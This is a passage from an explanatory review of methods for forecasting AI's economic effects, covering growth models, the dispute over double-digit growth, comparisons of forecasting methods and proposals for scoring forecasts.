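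GATE, the Epoch AI model that produces 30% growth by 2035, adds another feedback loop. Extra output funds more computing power, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI automates more work and raises output again. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70%.

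The first of those results is closer to the Anthropic Institute's than it looks, because AI also does 30% of the work in the extreme scenario, where growth is 15%. The models differ more in what happens next and in how much people invest. GATE assumes that a planner chooses investment to give households the best possible lifetime outcome. Cunningham puts the planner's ideal spending on AI in 2025 at about $25 trillion, not far below annual US GDP. Actual investors spent a small fraction of that, so GATE is better evidence of what an economy could do than of how this one will develop.

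Work that only people can do sets a limit on all this. The table returns to the simplified economy with labour as its only input and uses the elasticity of 0.5 from the Anthropic Institute model. It shows how far output could rise if AI did the remaining work for nothing and everyone moved to the jobs that were left:

| Share of work that only people can do | Highest possible output (1 = before AI) | Average growth if this takes 20 years |
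|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 5% a year |
| 40% | 6.3 | 10% a year |
| 20% | 25 | 17% a year |
| 10% | 100 | 26% a year |

Occupations outside the cognitive group employ 38% of American workers, so even free cognitive work would support growth of only about 10% a year for two decades. Sustaining faster growth for that long would require robots. But the limit is on the level of output, so an economy that automated the same work in five years would grow much faster during those years.

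### Random inputs and commercial scenarios

Three scenarios cover few of the possible combinations of inputs. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a range. The report compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace any worker or researcher.

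Across 1,000 runs, growth from 2025 to 2045 averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few extreme runs raise that average. At the median growth rates of 2.0% and 4.6%, it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

AI is a perfect substitute for people in Agent World, as it is in Korinek and Suh's model, yet growth in most runs is far below 18%. Each AI worker needs computing power, and in many runs there is not enough of it for AI to outnumber people by much. The number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support had the most influence on the results. Sytsma varied this number a thousandfold and calls it highly speculative, with no direct evidence for any value. The spread of the 1,000 results therefore reflects the ranges Sytsma chose and does not show how likely any growth rate is.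 Sytsma also assumes that AI is safe and that the transition is free of disruption.

Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* stays much closer to ordinary forecasts. In its central case, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5% over a decade, slowly enough to avoid a lasting rise in unemployment. Its three alternative scenarios are Breakthrough, Disruption and Disappointment. By 2060, GDP in the G7 countries is 8% higher in Breakthrough and 4% lower in Disappointment, where AI falls short of financial markets' expectations. The Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario reaches a gain of about 8% for the United States by 2030.

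In the Disruption scenario, productivity gains are similar to those in Breakthrough, but they lead to long-term unemployment because labour markets are rigid. Comparing the two scenarios separates the effect of the technology from that of the labour market, whereas the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios change both at once.

### The dispute over double-digit growth

People who work in AI often predict growth far outside past experience. Moll and Imas argue against several such predictions, including 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30% or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has suggested planning for years in the 2030s in which the economy doubles.

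The Baumol effect is one of the main reasons for such doubts. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) gives the example of farming. Past productivity gains left farming such a small part of the economy that doubling its productivity again would barely affect GDP, and the same could happen to office work.

The best reply is that AI could spread to so much of the economy, so quickly, that the Baumol effect would have little time to slow growth. Epoch AI's researchers were surprised that very fast growth appeared in GATE so reliably and so long before full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that AI workers could multiply much faster than people and would also produce ideas, so doubling the number of workers and machines could more than double output. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively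 rules out explosive growth.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu also appeals to history. Growth sped up greatly after the industrial revolution, and probably after the invention of farming, and poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. These catch-up cases show that factories, roads and workforces can expand that fast. They are weaker evidence about a country like the United States, which would have to develop new technology and ways of working instead of copying them.

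The Anthropic Institute model produces a year of 15% growth if AI spreads fast enough, even with poor substitution between tasks and almost no benefit from faster research, so the Baumol effect alone does not settle the dispute. Slow adoption is the stronger argument for Moll and Imas's position, because a twentyfold rise in AI use within a few years would require most firms to reorganise at once and obtain a lot of new equipment. Their case is also stronger against a decade of double-digit growth than against a single year.

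Investment is a different kind of evidence, since companies would not spend so much on AI without expecting a return. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses that spending to estimate a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. The long-run estimate is above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable but below double digits, and it depends on investors being right.

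According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner have bet that US real GDP per head will not rise by 15% or more within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such a rise is above 20%, although $240,000 might mean less to the winners in an economy growing that fast. Under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win by the start of 2030.

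## The methods compared on data, assumptions and emergent effects

No single method covers every step from AI's capabilities to their effect on who has a job. The table compares the methods by the question each suits best, what it requires, and how to tell if its results are wrong.

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Main simplifying assumption | Horizon | Emergent effects | How to prove it wrong |
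|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups | Have more exposed workers, firms or regions done worse? | Records of jobs and pay, plus exposure scores or AI use | Without AI, the groups would have changed alike | The past few months or years | Only those that have already happened and hit some groups harder | Show that the groups were already diverging, or that other data give a different gap |
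| Projecting trends | What happens if past patterns continue? | Decades of official statistics | Past relationships stay the same | A few quarters to ten years | Only those in the past data | Compare projections with outcomes |
| Adding up savings on tasks | How much could AI raise productivity? | Exposure scores, workplace experiments, wages | Changes are small and the economy is efficient | About ten years | None | Check the inputs; the total is hard to separate from other causes of growth |
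| Input-output analysis | How many workers does a given level of demand require, and where? | Sales between industries, workers per unit of output | Industries use inputs in fixed proportions | Before and after, or day by day in dynamic versions | Chains of orders; slumps only with added rules for spending | Compare output and jobs by industry with outcomes |
| Equilibrium models | Where do workers, wages and prices settle? | Input-output tables, elasticities | Markets clear and everyone finds work | Ten to twenty years | Those that work through prices, such as the Baumol effect | Compare predictions by industry with outcomes after a known shock |
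| Agent-based models | How does the adjustment unfold, and can it go wrong? | Detailed data on people and firms, rules of behaviour | People keep following the same rules | Up to three years for forecasts, decades for experiments | Slumps, bottlenecks and thresholds can arise in the simulation | Test forecasts out of sample and compare the rules with real behaviour |
| Scenario planning | Which plans work in several different futures? | Expert judgement | The chosen futures cover what matters | Five to thirty years | Only those the planners think of | Very hard, unless the scenarios contain dates and numbers |
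| Expert forecasts | How likely is each outcome? | Survey answers | Experts' judgement holds in new conditions | One to 25 years | Only those the experts think of | Score the probabilities; conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition occurs |

### The same shock with different answers

The invented economy produced these results when AI cut the labour needed in business services by 25%:

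| Method | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two regions | 300,000 jobs lost | No effect reaches both regions alike |
| Adding up savings | Productivity up 6% | A formula for small changes, which does not cover employment |
| Input-output analysis | 300,000 fewer workers needed, or 11.1% more demand to employ everyone | Firms can get all the extra capital they need |
| Equilibrium model | GDP up 6.6% or 11.2%, with nobody unemployed | Capital stays fixed or grows |
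| Sketch of a slump | Recovery within five or eight quarters, or 957,000 unemployed after five | How far unemployment reduces spending |

In the input-output calculation, 300,000 is the number of workers firms could do without if their sales stayed the same. In the regional comparison, 300,000 was a mistaken estimate of the net loss, which was actually 120,000.

The methods give fairly similar growth figures when they make the same assumption about capital. With fixed capital and everyone employed, adding up savings gives 6% and the equilibrium model gives 6.6%. If capital grows with output, dividing the 6% by the labour share gives 10%, while the other two methods give 11.1% and 11.2%. Economists who disagree about growth should therefore compare their assumptions about capital and the size of the saving before arguing about methods.

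The unemployment figures do not converge this way, because they depend on how people spend and look for work, which the economy's tables do not record. The choice between equations and simulated agents matters less here than it might seem. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) produce a slump with a macroeconomic framework in which automation moves income from workers to people who spend less of it. They also find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, which the sketch of the invented economy leaves out.

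### What each method gives up

Adding realistic detail to a model usually means adding parameters that nobody has measured. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024) points out that agent-based models often have hundreds of parameters, and fitting them all to data may be hopeless. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) examined a fairly small agent-based model with 14 parameters. It estimated that pinning down the least influential combination of parameters would take about 100,000 times as much data as pinning down the most influential one.

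This is less damaging than it sounds, because a parameter that barely affects the results does not need a precise value. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found that a few combinations of parameters largely determine the results, both in the agent-based model and in several DSGE models. But a parameter's influence can change with conditions. In the earlier example, two models fitted a moderate slump equally well, and the difference between them mattered only after a larger shock.

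Bouchaud recommends finding out what kinds of outcome a model can produce before fitting it to data. In the simulated economy where Gualdi and colleagues found a tipping point in unemployment, the outcome depends on how much debt firms can carry and how readily they hire and fire. The economy can settle at full employment, settle with some lasting unemployment, collapse, or have high employment interrupted by crises that no outside event causes. Changing the model's other details moves the boundaries between these four outcomes but doesn't eliminate any of them. A government preparing for AI most needs to know where the boundary between recovery and collapse is, since that determines which would follow if 300,000 workers were displaced.

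Bouchaud adds that the rules in these simulations are reasonable only while the economy behaves fairly normally. In a real collapse, central banks and others would change what they do. The simulations are therefore more credible about how a slump could start than about how deep it would get.

Comparisons between groups need fewer assumptions, some of which researchers can test, but the results apply only to narrow questions. The Danish study of chatbots, for example, is poor evidence about what AI agents will do to employment in 2030. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add a model of trade to turn their local estimate for robots into a national one, which made the result less certain.

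Equilibrium models give consistent results for the whole economy but usually leave out the disruption on the way to equilibrium. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* lists this omission as a gap in most current theory.

Consistent results can also be wrong. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, checked three prominent models that economists had used to predict the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The models drastically underestimated the effect on trade and missed much of the pattern across industries. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach later found suggestive evidence that newer trade theory could improve such predictions. Economists understand the effects of tariff cuts much better than those of AI, so forecasts of AI's effects on particular industries probably deserve even less confidence.

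Scenario planners can consider events for which no data exist, such as robots building robots. Scenario planning therefore covers the widest range of events of any method, but it is also the hardest to test, because a scenario without a probability or a date is compatible with almost any outcome.

### A published rating of the methods

Costa, Aparicio and Aparicio (2024), in *Socio-Economic Consequences of Generative AI*, rate eight methods on four criteria:

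| Method | Uncertainty | Robustness | Scalability | Resources required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based models | High | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Econometric models | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Input-output analysis | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Reinforcement learning | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
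| Surveys and interviews | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low | Low to moderate |
| Scenario analysis | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Policy analysis | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Delphi method | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

Reinforcement learning trains simulated decision-makers by trial and error. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, with feedback between rounds, until their answers settle.

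Costa and colleagues reviewed the literature and assigned the ratings themselves, mostly citing textbooks and general works on each method. They did not use a repeatable scoring procedure or compare any forecasts with outcomes. They say that the ratings are only for general comparison and that the right method depends on the question.

The uncertainty column is hard to interpret. Costa and colleagues first define it as a method's ability to handle uncertainty, but then say a high rating means the method relies on subjective judgements and assumptions, so a high rating could be either a strength or a weakness. They rate agent-based models high for the second reason, yet recommend them in the conclusion for highly uncertain situations.

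The scalability ratings are also doubtful. Econometric models score lower than agent-based ones, although economists routinely run regressions on the records of millions of workers. Robustness, defined as giving consistent results under different conditions, is not always desirable when forecasting AI, because a projection that stays the same however quickly AI improves is probably wrong.

The list of methods also leaves out equilibrium models and the method of adding up savings from individual tasks, the source of many of the best-known forecasts. Reinforcement learning is mainly a way of programming simulated agents, and policy analysts normally take their forecasts from other methods. The table is a reasonable first guide to what each method requires, but it helps little in deciding which forecast to believe.

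### How economists join the methods

Most large forecasts combine several methods. BLS, for instance, uses a macroeconomic model, an input-output table and regressions. The agent-based model of Austria includes input-output tables. Korinek and colleagues use scenarios to set the inputs of an economic model.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on survey data to imitate how households spend and work, then connects the simulated households to a conventional model of the economy. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital. Even an error within that range can be large compared with AI's effects. In an economy growing by 2% a year, 0.8% of output is almost five months' growth, and more than most forecasters expect AI to add in a year. Sudden turning points, such as the one in 2020, were harder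 to predict.

Combining methods lets economists answer questions that no single method covers, but errors in one part pass to the next. BLS requires its projections for individual industries to add up to the total from its model of the whole economy. According to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*, BLS projected 149.1 million jobs for 2024, excluding farm work and self-employment, but the actual total was 158.6 million. Even if BLS had predicted every industry's share correctly, it would have underestimated each industry's employment by 6%. Its projected total was still much closer than the 137.9 million from its simple benchmark.

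Errors in exposure scores affect even more forecasts. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The count is 5.5 million if tasks that need added software get zero weight, 36.2 million at half weight and 74.1 million at full weight. Data cannot settle the weight, because it is a choice about how much to count software that firms have not built yet. Economists still use these 2023 scores in studies published in 2026.

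Sources that seem independent can share an error. Of the five sources behind BLS's AI exposure categories, one is the 2023 ratings, another applies the same rating scheme with a different AI model, and a third, based on use of Claude, counts only tasks that the 2023 ratings treat as exposed. If the ratings wrongly class a task as unexposed, it scores zero in the third source no matter how often people use Claude for it. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

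*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that over 70% of workplace experiments test simple, well-defined tasks. Applying their average saving to all work exposed to AI can therefore bias a forecast.

Economists can also count the same effect twice. The estimate of six jobs lost per robot includes jobs in local shops that lost customers. If an economist puts that estimate into an agent-based model in which unemployed people spend less, the simulated shops lose customers again and the forecast exaggerates the job losses. To avoid this, the economist would need an estimate that covers only the jobs lost in the factories that installed robots.

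Climate scenarios show the risk of borrowing estimates from other studies. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, based the damage estimates in one set of its scenarios on a 2024 study in *Nature*, which the journal later retracted. The study's authors told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected their data and methods. In its *Statement regarding physical risk estimates*, the NGFS told users to take the retraction into account and repeated that its scenarios are not forecasts. But a bank that had used the numbers to estimate its losses would still have had the error in its results.

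### A single framework for jobs, prices and output

Forecasters can avoid inconsistencies by calculating all their estimates from the same few inputs. In a 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Verschuere and Cameron argue that forecasts conflict because economists estimate growth, jobs and prices separately and pay too little attention to how fast AI spreads.

Their framework starts from "workflow completeness", the share of a job's tasks that AI can finish from beginning to end. They put it at about 12% in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service. They combine it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a process:

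overall speed = 1 / (human share + AI share / speed of AI)

If AI does 80% of a job four times as fast as a person, the whole job goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/4) = 2.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would go only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the other fifth.

Four rates then determine how quickly each industry approaches its limit:

- **Innovation:** how fast AI becomes able to do new tasks.
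- **Deployment:** how fast firms give workers the tools.
- **Adoption:** how fast firms and workers reorganise their work to benefit from them.
- **Displacement:** how fast AI moves from helping workers to replacing them.

Verschuere and Cameron forecast that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to annual US output within five years and $2 trillion in the longer term. They also expect it to eliminate about 20 million jobs and lower the price level by 7–8%.

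Separating adoption from displacement is useful because the first mainly affects productivity and the second employment. But with one framework for everything, one wrong input affects every result. Verschuere and Cameron treat the limits as permanent, arguing that better software does not remove physical, regulated or personal work. However, better AI could improve robots, and governments can change regulations.

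The 20 million jobs are about an eighth of US wage and salary jobs, and the $2 trillion is roughly 6% of GDP. Output per remaining worker would have to rise by more than a fifth if none of the displaced people found other work. If they all did, total employment would not fall, and the 20 million would be the number of people who had to change jobs.

Verschuere and Cameron's evidence that AI has already had large effects is weaker than their framework. They find that output in 2026 is $642 billion above its earlier trend and that productivity has risen most in the industries most exposed to AI. But the pandemic also affected those industries differently from others, as it did in the official comparison of industries by early AI use. Verschuere and Cameron work for a trading firm and disclose that they could benefit if AI-related investments rise in value.

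*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings working paper, proposes a single framework for two opposing views of AI's economic effects. Many economists treat AI as ordinary capital and predict gradual change, while some computer scientists apply AI's rapid improvement to the whole economy and predict explosive growth. The paper argues that intelligence can grow as fast as computing, but machines, buildings and the workforce cannot. A shared framework makes it easier to find the assumption behind a disagreement, though researchers still need evidence to settle it.

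### Lee's proposal for scoring forecasts

Lee proposes that researchers state exactly what they are predicting, for whom and by when, and then score the predictions repeatedly as results arrive. Targets could include which tasks AI takes over, how many firms adopt it, and how employment changes in particular occupations. Researchers would report results separately for different regions and groups of workers, because an accurate average can hide large errors.

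For probabilities, Lee suggests measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten occupations a 90% chance of shrinking, another gives each a 60% chance, and six shrink. The first forecaster's average score is

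(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

and the second's is 0.24. The first forecaster does worse because being confidently wrong four times costs more than being confidently right six times gains.

Lee also wants shared competitions, in which teams with different methods use the same data and rules. Labour-market specialists would choose the targets so that the teams work on questions that matter. This would make it much easier to compare, say, an agent-based model with a survey of experts. Researchers now test them on different countries, periods and outcomes.

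Lee argues that better forecasts would help firms decide whether to invest and workers decide whether to retrain, because both already rely on expectations about AI. Lee is responding to some people's objection that markets will adjust to AI without forecasts.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because employment statistics arrive late and are later revised, and a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. Competitions over short periods could also reward forecasters who always predict little change, since growth and employment usually change slowly. Scoring the earlier steps in a forecast would help. In the invented economy, a forecaster could predict how many workers business services will need per $1m of output in two years. If the prediction is 4.5 and the result is 5.5, AI is spreading more slowly or saving less labour than expected, and the forecaster can correct the longer forecast before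 anyone knows AI's effect on unemployment.

### Which method to use for which decision

A government that wants to know whether AI has already reduced youth employment should compare groups exposed to AI with unexposed groups, preferably in several datasets. It should not multiply the employment gap between them by the whole workforce to get a national figure.

Trend projections are hard to improve on for next year's budget, because AI's effect on the whole economy is still small. To project debt over several decades, a budget office also needs scenarios, like those in the fiscal study by Dynan and colleagues. The office can quickly set the productivity growth in each scenario by adding up savings on tasks, but it also has to make assumptions about wages and profits, because governments usually tax them differently.

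A town considering a data centre can use input-output analysis to estimate how much work the project will bring to local suppliers, but it should subtract imports and ask how many of the workers would have had jobs anyway. A trade ministry that wants to know how AI abroad will affect exports needs an equilibrium model with several countries.

Officials designing retraining schemes can use an agent-based model based on observed job moves to find workers whose likely next jobs are also disappearing. BLS projections can help them choose which occupations to train people for, as long as they account for the BLS assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace.

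Central banks and unemployment insurance funds need models in which job losses reduce spending. Knowing how large a shock the economy could absorb, and which policies would raise that limit, is more useful to them than a forecast of the unemployment rate. They should run several models with different rules and plan for a slump if more than one model produces it.

Expert forecasts are the most direct source of probabilities for a government deciding whether to pay now for protection it may never need. Scenario planning is more useful earlier, for finding dangers the experts were not asked about, and for choosing cheap measures that would help in most futures.
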